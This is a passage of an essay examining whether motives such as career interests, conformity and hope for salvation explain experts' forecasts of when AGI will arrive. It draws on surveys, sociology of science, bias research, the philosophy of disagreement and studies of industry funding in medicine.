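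They might still gain in other ways. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that think tanks and universities benefit when people believe a new technology is dangerous, because those people come to them for advice. A nearby danger presumably creates more demand for advice than a distant one. But if a salary, a grant or attention counts as a motive, almost anyone who publishes a forecast has one, and pointing to motives no longer helps us decide whom to believe.

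The forecasts of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, are harder to explain by the motives that either side alleges. In 2019 another commenter listed them among prominent researchers who had said that AGI was far away. By 2026 both were co-authors of the paper by Chan and colleagues that predicted full automation of AI research by 2028. A fixed interest in their own reputations would not easily explain such a large change.

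Outsiders can't check a forecaster's secret reasons, as Taylor's colleague said, but the forecaster may have honest grounds for keeping them secret. One commenter compared AGI with nuclear weapons, whose feasibility physicists could sensibly have avoided discussing in public. Another proposed that forecasters publish their full range of dates and say how much of it rests on reasons they won't share, so that readers could decide how much to discount the forecast.

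Six years later, a commenter returned to the discussion and admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. The commenter wrote that, whatever their incentives, the "AI boosters" had been right in 2019 that most people underrated AI. The boosters' motives were therefore weak evidence of whether they were right, although their being right about this doesn't show that AGI is near.

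### Conformity

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025 predicted that AGI would not arrive by 2030. Most of its arguments were technical or economic, but it also described the people who promote short forecasts as an insular subculture who were "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other". In another discussion on the forum, a commenter called the belief in AGI by 2030 primarily a sociological phenomenon. The commenter thought the case for AGI by 2030 had weakened since 2015, because the time left had shrunk from fifteen years to less than five.

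Another user replied that this was the wrong comparison. In 2025 people were asking whether AGI would arrive within five years, so we should compare the evidence for that with the evidence in 2015 for AGI by 2020. On that comparison the case had become dramatically stronger, and people outside effective altruism had changed their minds as well. The reply seems right, since ESPAI's forecasts had also become much shorter after ChatGPT came out.­

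Critics also tend to infer the EA community's beliefs from its work. In a reply to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a commenter argued that even a 10% chance that current methods lead to AGI would more than justify the community's work on AI. Someone can therefore spend a career preparing for early AGI while thinking it probably won't happen.

A survey can partly test whether members of this community copy one another. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site. Respondents ranked the three people whose views on timelines they relied on most, and could name themselves if they relied on their own judgment.

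The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. A middle group consisted of Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027. The results were broadly the same when Clarke and McCaffary weighted first choices more heavily than second and third ones. They also grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because they thought the three relied on similar assumptions or arguments.

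The community's forecasts are therefore far from independent. If thirty people take their date from Cotra, their agreement is roughly as informative as Cotra's forecast alone. This is a good reason not to count each forecast of AGI soon as separate evidence.

But copying doesn't explain why the forecasts are short. One reader of the results admitted to being heavily influenced by Cotra's dates of 2040 or 2050 and by Kokotajlo's five to seven years, despite not finding their methods all that persuasive. Anyone who copied Cotra in 2022 would have expected AGI in roughly two or three decades, which is a long forecast. To explain a short one, the critics would also have to explain why people chose to copy Kokotajlo, or why Cotra's forecast wasn't later.

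The survey has serious limits. Anyone could respond, and the answers show whom people relied on but not how heavily. It is also unclear when a borrowed view becomes one's own. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the post that advertised the survey, gives the example of someone who spends 30 minutes putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and gets a median of 2030. Respondents would differ on whether that counts as their own view or as relying on Cotra. A commenter suspected that people overstate their independence because the community admires it, in which case they relied on others more than the survey shows.

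The survey also doesn't include a comparison group of people who expect AGI to take longer. Few ESPAI respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so many of them may have taken their dates from other people too.

### Religious hope

Several critics compare the expectation of AGI to millenarianism, the belief that a sudden upheaval will soon replace the present world with a perfect one. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) finds magical thinking and a desire for transcendence in this expectation. Hanna and Bender write about a "robot god" that believers expect to rescue humanity, and mention that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the office.

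Parts of the comparison are clearly true of some people, but it is too broad. Hanna and Bender apply it both to people who expect limitless abundance and to people who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. Wishful thinking can't easily explain why someone expects to be killed. Perhaps both groups enjoy feeling that they live at a turning point in history, but then the charge would apply to anyone who predicts a very large change, including people who turn out to be right.

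The futurist Ray Kurzweil is probably the best individual example. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces his interest in future technology to his father's death from a heart attack at 57, as Kurzweil himself does, and reports that he is certain his father will be back soon. Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. His grief explains why he cares about the subject, but he supports his forecasts by extrapolating trends in computing, which readers can check regardless of his motives.

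### The Maes-Garreau law

If people expect AGI because they hope it will save them from death, they should tend to predict it for the last years of their own lives. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, proposed this in 2007 and named it the Maes-Garreau law after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to move their minds into computers, and compared them with the year each predictor would turn 70. The dates matched in every case, but nobody kept the data.

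Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these forecasts to a single year, usually by taking the median or the middle of a range. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) placed the arrival of AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, and they concluded that the law was false.

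The 22% figure is hard to interpret alone, because some predictions would fall near the end of the predictor's life by chance. In an informal online analysis of the database, 31 of 65 predictions had AI arriving before the predictor's death and 34 after it, assuming that people live to 80. If most predictors were hoping to be saved, we would expect more of them to have predicted AI within their lifetimes.

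AI Impacts tested the law more clearly with a later version of the database. If the law held, a 30-year-old would predict AI in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, which is practically zero.

This is fairly good evidence against the law for human-level AI, but it can't rule out wishful thinking. Maes could still have been right about the predictions she collected, which were about moving a mind into a computer, because that might save people from death and human-level AI wouldn't necessarily. AI Impacts suggests also checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. The database is too old to include people who now expect AGI within a few years. A 35-year-old who expects AGI by 2030 isn't predicting that it will arrive just before he dies, but he may have other hopes that make an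 early date attractive.

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for a different suspicion, that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away. Such a date is convenient because it makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but is too distant for anyone to prove her wrong during her current career. About a third of the predictions they classified as expert were 16 to 25 years ahead. Non-expert predictions and predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

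However, the comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently mistaken a spreadsheet column on how each prediction was justified for one on who was an expert. Kurzweil and at least four others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again. AGI researchers placed AGI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

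The career explanation fits this, since AGI researchers gain the most if people think AGI is near. But selection could explain it just as well, as it could at the safety summit. Armstrong also warned that the data were extremely sparse.

### Lighthill on why men build robots

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which badly damaged British academics' confidence in AI, mentioned a theory that men do creative work, including science, to compensate for being unable to give birth. Its main author, the applied mathematician James Lighthill, wrote that if that were true, building robots might be the ideal compensation. His evidence was that most robots operated in something like a child's world, where they did puzzles, recognized pictures and built towers of bricks.

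Lighthill called this a "highly uncertain hypothesis" and admitted that he might be quite wrong about it. He also gave a more ordinary explanation, that limited computing power restricted robots to simple surroundings such as a table with colored blocks.

The theory was about why men build robots, not when they expect to succeed. Lighthill used a better method for forecasts. Respected scientists had written to him that machines might have human-scale general intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he recommended comparing earlier predictions with what had happened since. He also gave a technical reason for the field's disappointments, the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows far faster than the amount of knowledge it uses.

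John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, ignored the theory about childbirth in his reply, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, and complained instead that Lighthill had overlooked the field's main purpose, the study of problem solving itself. But McCarthy conceded that some researchers had published predictions that failed. They believed that the general methods they had invented could handle any problem, and they might have met their dates if they had been right. McCarthy himself had bet £250 that chess programs would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978. His explanation for the failed predictions requires no hidden motive, and someone who overestimates scaling today could be making the same honest mistake.

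### The charges in pairs

Each charge against long forecasters has a rough counterpart.

| Charge against long forecasters | Made by | Counterpart against short forecasters | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are protecting careers that AGI would make pointless | Hoskins | They attract money and attention by promising AGI soon | Taylor, Hanna and Bender |
| They say what sounds respectable because they fear looking foolish | Yudkowsky | They repeat the dates that their community favors | Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum |
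| They find the idea of thinking machines too dreadful to accept | Turing | They hope that AGI will bring salvation or save them from death | Heaven, Kelly |
| They haven't used the strongest models | Hoskins | They rely on secret evidence that nobody else can check | Taylor |
| They don't count engineering as real progress | Hoskins | They mistake skill at predicting words for general ability | Hanna and Bender |
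| They expect the future to resemble a slower past | Hoskins | They expect one general method to solve every problem | McCarthy |

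## Why do researchers explain their opponents' views by motive?

Biochemists made similar charges against one another in a dispute unrelated to AI. In 1979 and 1980 the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed 34 British and American scientists who studied how cells handle energy, about half of those in the two countries who published regularly on the subject. The interviews averaged between two and a half and three hours. Gilbert and Mulkay describe them in *A possible history of the field*, a chapter of their 1984 book.

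These scientists had spent much of the previous two decades arguing about how cells make ATP, a molecule that moves and stores energy. According to the older theory, an unidentified chemical carried energy to the reaction that makes ATP. Researchers searched for this chemical for years and never found it. In 1961 a scientist whom Gilbert and Mulkay call Spencer proposed instead that cells move protons across a membrane and get energy when the protons flow back. By the time of the interviews, Spencer's theory dominated the field and had won him prizes, but some prominent researchers still rejected it.

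### Evidence for us, personality for them

In another chapter, *Accounting for error*, Gilbert and Mulkay examined how the scientists explained their colleagues' mistakes. The scientists nearly always attributed their own beliefs to experiments and their opponents' beliefs to causes such as dogmatism, stupidity, a threat to status or fear of losing grants. One supporter of Spencer's theory said he had "no axe to grind", so he found it easy to go where the evidence pointed. He thought his opponents had too much invested in the old theory. Pugh, one of the opponents he named, said people believed Spencer's theory the way they might believe a religion, because their parents had.

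Gilbert and Mulkay counted 65 explanations of this kind in the transcripts. In 60 of them, the speaker attributed the view they considered correct to evidence and the one they considered mistaken to personal or social factors. Supporters and opponents of Spencer's theory did this with equal enthusiasm. At most five explanations treated both sides alike.

The explanations often conflicted. Two of Spencer's supporters said that a leading opponent, Gowan, had never understood the theory because he disliked it too much to make the effort. Yet one of them also called Gowan brilliant, and several other scientists described him as extremely hard-working. Gowan had understood the theory well enough to produce experimental results that its supporters had to work hard to answer. He thought that Spencer had won over students with privately printed, unreviewed books.

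If every explanation were true, every major scientist in the field would have been incompetent and swayed by something other than evidence. Some must therefore be wrong, but Gilbert and Mulkay could not tell which from the interviews.

Some of the suspicion in the field had a better basis. Many of the scientists recalled a researcher called Smith who said he had identified the missing chemical. The head of his laboratory announced the discovery at a conference, then withdrew it when Smith could not reproduce his results under supervision. Smith's colleagues could base their doubts on the failed experiment rather than on guesses about his personality.

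Another scientist, Roberts, was unsure whether Spencer was right about how many protons cross the membrane for each molecule of ATP, so he prepared an explanation for each outcome. He could say that Spencer's opponents had rushed their experiments or that Spencer's intuition had misled him, but he would know which to use only after the field had settled the question. People who argue about AGI can likewise say that the professors were protecting their careers if it arrives in 2029, or that the executives were trying to sell their products if it hasn't arrived by 2060.

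Gilbert and Mulkay studied a single field and used interviews, which encourage people to look back and explain how others went wrong. The historian Steven Shapin replied that scientists talk differently in published papers, notebooks, after-dinner speeches and interviews, and that historians shouldn't trust any one of these over the others. Gilbert and Mulkay also found the same pattern in a letter and in a historical article that a leading biochemist wrote for his colleagues, but they admitted they didn't know how common it was in everyday conversation. Much of the talk about motives in the AGI debate comes from blog posts and podcasts, and it may be rarer in technical papers.

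### Bloor's symmetry principle

Some philosophers have defended looking for social causes only when someone is wrong. Larry Laudan, for example, argued that sociologists should explain a belief only if its rational merits cannot explain it. David Bloor, a founder of the "Strong Programme" in the sociology of science at the University of Edinburgh, had proposed the opposite in 1976. Under his symmetry principle, the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones. Shahryari (2021) explains in *A Tension in the Strong Program* that Bloor did not mean that every belief has the same cause. If a historian traces one astronomer's mistake to his training and funding, she should also look at the training and funding of the astronomer who got it right.

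In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor said that he wanted equal curiosity about true and false beliefs. That doesn't make them equally valid, though critics have often taken him to mean that all beliefs are equally good. He also rejected the idea that evidence has no influence on scientists.

The main objection to the principle is that good reasons can explain a belief in a way that other causes don't. Freedman (2005) makes this case in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*. She agrees with Bloor that standards of good reasoning come from society, but points out that they still affect what people believe. Sometimes a person holds a belief only because it meets those standards, and Freedman asks how that could be the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. Putting all of these in one category loses the difference between someone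 who checked the evidence and someone who ignored it.

Shahryari raises a related problem for Bloor, who thinks that reasons are a kind of social cause. If they are, a historian who explains true beliefs by reasons and false beliefs by social pressure is using social causes for both, so Bloor can't accuse her of treating them differently.

Freedman's objection seems right, but a weaker version of the principle still holds. We can ask the same questions about both sides of a dispute and accept "she looked at the evidence" as a possible answer for either. This is particularly useful for AGI because nobody yet knows when it will arrive, so we can't reserve explanations by motive for the people who turn out to be wrong. Someone who shortened her forecast after ChatGPT came out may have been responding to what it could do or to the excitement around her, and someone who kept a long forecast may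 have been stubborn or may have already expected such a system.

### The certainty trough

A person's distance from a technology may also affect how much they trust it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed this idea in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. The people who built these systems knew how messy the tests were, so they had some doubts about the missiles' accuracy. People who were committed to the missile program but only used its results were much more confident. Doubt was high again among people who were alienated from the program or preferred a rival technology, such as bomber aircraft. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology dips in the middle.

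In AI, the makers would be the researchers who train frontier models, and the committed users would include many executives, investors and enthusiastic customers. The alienated would include critics such as Hanna and Bender, and perhaps academics whose methods have lost out to scaling. Company leaders' bold forecasts fit this picture fairly well if we count the leaders as managers rather than makers.

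But the trough concerns confidence in existing machines, and AGI doesn't exist. An engineer who sees a model fail every day may trust it less than a customer does. She may also expect AGI sooner than the customer does, because she has seen the last three models overcome failures that looked just as serious. We can't tell from the trough which experience will affect her forecast more.

The available surveys can't settle this. LEAP found no systematic difference between its industry members and its other experts, but "industry" can include people who train models, people who manage them and people who sell products based on them. The surveys also tend to report medians, while the trough describes how certain people are. A proper test would compare the width of the full range of dates given by makers, managers, users and critics.

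The pattern may not hold for every technology either. In a 2005 study of climate modelers, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that makers were not always the best judges of their models' weaknesses. Some had put so much of their careers into the models that they found it hard to criticize them, while scientists who worked mainly with observations could be more skeptical.

### Why other people seem biased

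In a 1996 chapter, the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described an outlook they called naive realism. People assume they see the world as it is, and that any reasonable person with the same information would agree. When someone disagrees, they conclude that the person lacks information, is too lazy or irrational to reason properly, or is biased by ideology or self-interest. Hoskins's claims about long forecasters fit this list closely, since he says they lack access to the best models, reason badly from the past and are protecting their careers.

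Ross and Ward discussed an experiment by Elizabeth Newton in which people tapped the rhythms of well-known songs on a table. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognize about half of the songs, but the listeners recognized only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and did not take into account that the listeners heard only knocking. The experiment shows how badly people can judge what others perceive, but no participant accused another of bias, so it supports only part of the theory.

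There is better evidence that people expect others to agree with them. In 1977 Ross and two colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most other students would make the same choice. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, tested two other scenarios from the 1977 paper on thousands of people and found the same effect in both.

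Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. In surveys they published in 2002, students and airport travelers read descriptions of several common biases and, on average, rated themselves as less prone to them than the average American, their classmates or their fellow travelers. In a follow-up study, participants rated their own qualities, then read that most people rate themselves too favorably. Among those who had rated themselves better than average, 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

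Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original studies in three preregistered experiments with 969 people and again found a blind spot. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect against it. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other people's. AI experts are therefore unlikely to be immune. But some people really are less biased than average, so the finding can't show that any particular person is wrong to claim this.

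The most relevant experiments are about self-interest. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998) asked students whether they would give blood, either for $15 or for nothing. 73% were willing to do it for the money and 63% for nothing. The students guessed that 62% of their peers would do it for the money and only 33% for nothing. They expected the payment to make a difference of 29 percentage points, but it made a difference of 10.

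Brick and colleagues (2021) repeated two of Miller and Ratner's studies in preregistered experiments, and people again overestimated the effect of self-interest. If the same is true of AI forecasts, critics probably exaggerate how much a salary or a threatened career affects a forecast. But $15 for giving blood is small compared with shares in an AI company, and the experiments tested beliefs about a choice rather than about a forecast, which is supposed to state what someone believes. The experiments are a reason to lower our estimate of money's effect on forecasts, but they don't show how large that effect is.

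### Do AI researchers know what their peers think?

Researchers who misjudge how many of their colleagues hold a view may look for the causes of a trend that doesn't exist. The NLP Community Metasurvey tested for such mistakes among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 people in the field whether they agreed with various controversial statements, and what share of their peers they thought would agree. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree, but 17% did.

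Skeptics about scaling were therefore a large majority, but many of them must have thought that nearly half the field disagreed with them. Such a skeptic might conclude that money or fashion had led many of her colleagues to believe the hype, when most of them didn't believe it. The survey took place before ChatGPT came out, so the shares have probably changed since. This question also wasn't about when AGI would arrive.

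A smaller survey found a mistake in the other direction. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts in early 2025 how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040. They also asked the experts to guess the median answer of others in their own area, and paid them partly according to the accuracy of their guesses.

| Group | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
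|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy (18 people) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research (18) | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science (20) | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting (7) | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts thought their peers were considerably more doubtful than they were, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The digital minds researchers made a smaller error in the same direction, which could easily be due to chance. The forecasters erred in the opposite direction, but there were only seven of them.

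Caviola and Saad suggest several reasons. People who expect digital minds soon may keep quiet because of professional pressure, which would make their view look rarer than it is. The respondents may also have thought they had special insight, or that their peers were too cautious. Or the survey may have attracted people with early forecasts, and the respondents may not have allowed for this. In that case the AI experts might have judged their field correctly and misjudged only who had taken the survey. The question was also about conscious machines, and someone can expect AGI soon without expecting it to be conscious.

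The 2023 ESPAI question about disagreement with the typical AI researcher did concern AGI-like systems, but it was less precise. Of the 671 people who answered Grace and colleagues, 46% said they disagreed "a moderate amount", the most common answer. That could mean five years or thirty, and respondents weren't asked whether their own date was earlier or later. Unlike the other two surveys, this one therefore can't show how wrong people were about their peers.

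The NLP researchers overestimated their peers' enthusiasm and the AI experts underestimated it, so no simple rule can correct these guesses. Anyone who says a colleague is following the crowd should first find out what most of the field believes.

### Why frequent accusations are weak evidence

If people tend to see bias in anyone who disagrees with them, we should expect both sides of the AGI debate to accuse each other of bad motives, whether or not the accusations are true. An accusation is therefore weak evidence of a bad motive. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that career worries led a professor to forecast a later date for AGI. Her critics would accuse her of this 90% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false, because her forecast would puzzle them just as much either way. Hearing the accusation should raise your estimate from 50% to about 51%. Hearing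 it again from ten people who have all read the same essay should add almost nothing.

The same calculation applies to an executive whose critics say he predicts AGI by 2029 to please investors. An accusation would be stronger evidence if critics rarely made it against innocent people, or if it came with something others could check, as in Smith's case.

None of this shows that the accusations are false, since a critic with a large bias blind spot can still be right about someone else's bias. It would be a mistake to dismiss the critics because psychologists have explained why people make such accusations. That too would explain a view without considering the evidence for it.

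Beamish, who disagreed with Spencer about the proton experiments, was one of the few biochemists who treated both sides alike. He said each camp believed the other was emotionally involved. He couldn't see how Spencer could reject his results, and he suspected Spencer felt the same way about him. Beamish still thought Spencer was wrong, and he had decided there was little point in arguing with him.

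## What would count as evidence that a motive shaped a forecast?

Motives sometimes distort what experts say, but to show that this has happened, a critic needs evidence about the forecaster, not just an accusation. Even that evidence would not prove the forecast wrong.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin rather than the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream isn't evidence about benzene, but the molecule is a ring, and chemists accepted this because it explained their experiments. Similarly, a professor might have first doubted that AGI was near because the idea upset her, and later found good reasons for her doubt.

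A belief's origin can still matter. If our only reason to expect AGI in 2060 is a professor's forecast, and we learn that she chose the year to please a grant committee, we lose that reason, but we haven't learned that AGI will come sooner.

In his essay collection *God in the Dock*, C. S. Lewis described a common version of the fallacy, in which people assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining why he believes what he does. Lewis called it Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At age five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and Bulver realizes that he will never need to refute anyone.

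Lewis gives the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, we have to check his arithmetic, not study his psychology. It's worth asking whether his wish to be rich misled him only if we find a mistake. Lewis also points out that both sides can argue as Bulver does. A comfortable parson had a motive for telling poor workers that heaven would reward them, and a modern unbeliever has a motive for hoping that nobody will judge him. Neither motive helps us decide whether Christianity is true.

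This advice is harder to follow with AGI, because nobody can check a forecast for 2060 until the date is much closer. People can check some of the reasoning behind it, such as an estimate of how much training data is left, but often they have little to go on except the expert's word. If the man with the large bank balance asked for a loan and wouldn't show us his accounts, we would be right to consider his motives.

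### How a motive weakens testimony

If an expert argues that AGI is far off because language models need far more data than people do, others can check that reason, and her salary has no effect on whether it is true. If she says only that AGI is far off and that she has studied the subject for thirty years, she is asking us to trust her judgment, so anything that makes it less reliable matters. Most forecasts combine reasons that others can check with judgments they have to trust. A motive can also affect which arguments an expert mentions. An executive might describe only the tests on which his company's models have improved. We should then look for the other tests rather than disbelieve the results he gave.

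An invented example shows how much difference a motive can make. Suppose you think AGI is equally likely to be near or far off, and you ask an expert with nothing to gain. She has a 70% chance of saying "far off" if AGI is far off, and a 30% chance of mistakenly saying it if AGI is near. If she says "far off", the probability you assign to AGI being far off should rise from 50% to 70%, which is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3).

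Her colleague's career depends on AGI being far off. He has a 90% chance of saying "far off" if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false. His saying so should therefore raise your estimate only to about 53%, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8). You learn very little, because he would probably have said it even if it were false. It would take about seven such experts, judging independently, to move your estimate as far as the one disinterested expert did.

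His statement still gives you no reason to think that AGI is near. It would only if he were more likely to say "far off" when AGI was near than when it wasn't. That could happen if researchers denied the threat more firmly as it got closer, as Russell's bus driver might. But a critic would need separate evidence of that pattern, since having a stake doesn't imply it.

The colleague is much more informative when he speaks against his interests. He has only a 10% chance of saying "near" if AGI is far off and a 20% chance if it is near. Hearing him say it should raise your estimate that AGI is near to 67%, close to the 70% you would reach if the disinterested expert said it.

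The result depends on how strongly the stake affects what he says. If it raised the two probabilities only to 75% and 35%, hearing him say "far off" would move you to 68%, and you could more or less ignore his career. So a critic has to show both that an expert has a motive and roughly how large its effect is.

### Discounting someone who disagrees

Philosophers have argued about when it is reasonable to discount the opinion of an equally capable person who disagrees with you. *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (Christensen, 2014) gives two examples. In one, you attend a music contest and are sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, but he turns out to be Aksel's father, so you can keep your opinion. In the other, you and a friend split a restaurant bill in your heads, as you often do, and the two of you have been right equally often in the past.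 You get $43 each and she gets $45. Here you should become much less confident in your answer, even if it is right.

When judging how far to trust someone who disagrees with you, you may not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own view. Christensen calls this rule Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. You can discount a father's praise of his child's playing because you knew before you heard anyone play that parents overrate their children. But if you discount a friend only because she got a different answer to a sum, you are assuming that your own answer was correct. Likewise, someone who expects AGI by 2030 can't argue that a professor who says 2060 must be wrong and so must be protecting her career.

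Independence doesn't require you to defer to everyone. In Christensen's view, you should move toward other people's opinions only to the extent that you have strong reasons, independent of the dispute, to think they are well informed and reason well. He doesn't think he has to doubt evolution just because many Americans reject it.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects to the view that equally capable people who disagree should split the difference. Suppose two of them study the same evidence, which supports a 20% chance that some claim is true. One correctly says 20% and the other says 80%. If both move to 50%, the evidence they started with no longer affects the answer, and Kelly thinks it should. But he thinks the person who was right should still give the other's opinion some weight. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less certain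 of it when one colleague after another rejects it, but the proof is still strong evidence.

Christensen accepts that the original evidence counts. He replies that responding properly to a colleague's disagreement doesn't repair an earlier mistake, so the person who started at 80% can still be unreasonable at 50%. Other philosophers have challenged the rule itself. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to Independence and proposes a revised version. Justin (2025) writes in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that philosophers have mostly criticized the view that disagreement should make us much less confident.

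For AGI, Kelly's argument means that a researcher who has carefully studied the evidence on scaling can give that evidence some weight even when good colleagues read it differently, though she can't be sure that she is the one who read it correctly. Ballantyne (2015) points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that both camps allow her to discount a colleague if she has good independent reasons to think him biased.

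But such reasons are easy to find. Christensen imagines a liberal and a conservative arguing about whether a higher minimum wage helps the poor. The liberal discounts conservative economists because economists are well paid and tend to benefit from unregulated employment. The conservative discounts liberal economists because universities tend to hire people who share their politics. Neither reason relies on a claim about the minimum wage, so both seem to obey Independence. Still, discrediting opponents indirectly supports what we already believe, and Christensen warns that we will probably overestimate the strength of our reasons for doing it.

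According to Ballantyne, a good charge of bias needs reason to think that some factor tends to bias judgments on the question, that it applies to this person, and that nothing we know of counteracts it. For example, if Aksel's father were a professional music judge with special training in avoiding favoritism, being a father would no longer be enough reason to dismiss his judgment. Critics of AGI forecasts, including Hoskins and Taylor, usually show only that such a factor applies, without measuring how far it moves a forecast.

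People also can't show that their opponents are biased by pointing out that they feel unbiased themselves. Ballantyne compares them with a pilot at high altitude who knows that lack of oxygen impairs judgment without making people feel confused. She needs an oxygen detector, because checking her own thoughts won't help. An AI researcher who knows about the bias blind spot is in a similar position. Christensen's discussion of large groups suggests that even being sure of her own motives wouldn't help her much, because she can't vouch for the hundreds of other people who share her forecast.

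### What a motive explanation must predict

A critic who thinks that a motive affects forecasts should be able to predict three things.

- Forecasts should vary with the stake. If fear of becoming obsolete lengthens forecasts, researchers whose methods compete with scaling should give later dates than otherwise similar researchers whose methods benefit from it.
- Forecasts should change when the stake changes. An executive who predicts AGI early to raise the value of his shares should become more cautious after selling them.
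- People without the stake should not make the same error. If professors underestimated progress because of their careers, people with no career in AI should have done better.

The critic has to say before seeing the forecast whether the motive would make it longer or shorter. Wounded pride, for example, could do either, so without that prediction, a forecast of either length wouldn't be evidence that pride shaped it.

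Comparing errors also requires forecasts whose outcomes are known, which for now means forecasts about benchmarks, computing power or revenue rather than AGI. If people with no career stake make the same error, a career motive is probably not its main cause. It could still contribute, since professors might have been wrong out of pride and the public out of inattention.

### How medicine tested a claim about interests

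Medical researchers have tested a similar claim, that company funding affects a study's results. Andreas Lundh and colleagues summarized this research in 2017 for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely than other studies to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions.

That difference alone could have an innocent explanation, because companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly with one another. Companies had sponsored 33 of the 42 reports, and about 90% of those favored the sponsor's drug. Each drug tended to win when its own maker paid, so olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, and these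 results can't all be right.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues showed one way this can happen by comparing journal articles on antidepressants with the records of 74 trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in journals and 11 appeared in articles that made the results look positive.

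The claim about sponsorship is therefore well supported but limited. Lundh and colleagues found that industry studies did about as well as others on most standard checks of quality, so a reader often couldn't have spotted the bias in a single trial. A doctor also can't work out which trials are wrong from an average difference of 27%. If she assumed that every drug with a company-funded trial was useless, she would deny her patients many drugs that work.

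Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero studied something closer to a forecast, the conclusions that experts draw from a body of evidence. In 1998 they analyzed 106 review articles on passive smoking. Among reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. This difference doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies could choose whom to support and had good reason to choose scientists who already doubted the danger.

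### Self-selection and other confounders

The biggest obstacle to testing for motives in AI is that people choose their employers, and their forecasts can influence that choice. Imagine 1,000 new PhDs, of whom 200 expect AGI within ten years. Half of those 200 join companies that are trying to build it, and so do a tenth of the other 800. The companies now employ 180 of the graduates, and 56% of them expect AGI within ten years, compared with 12% of the 820 who went elsewhere. A survey would find this gap even though no one's forecast had been changed by their salary or colleagues.

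People can also leave because of their beliefs. An employee who decides that AGI is decades away may lose interest in the company's mission and go back to a university. The gap would then grow every year, and working at the company would appear to shorten people's forecasts.

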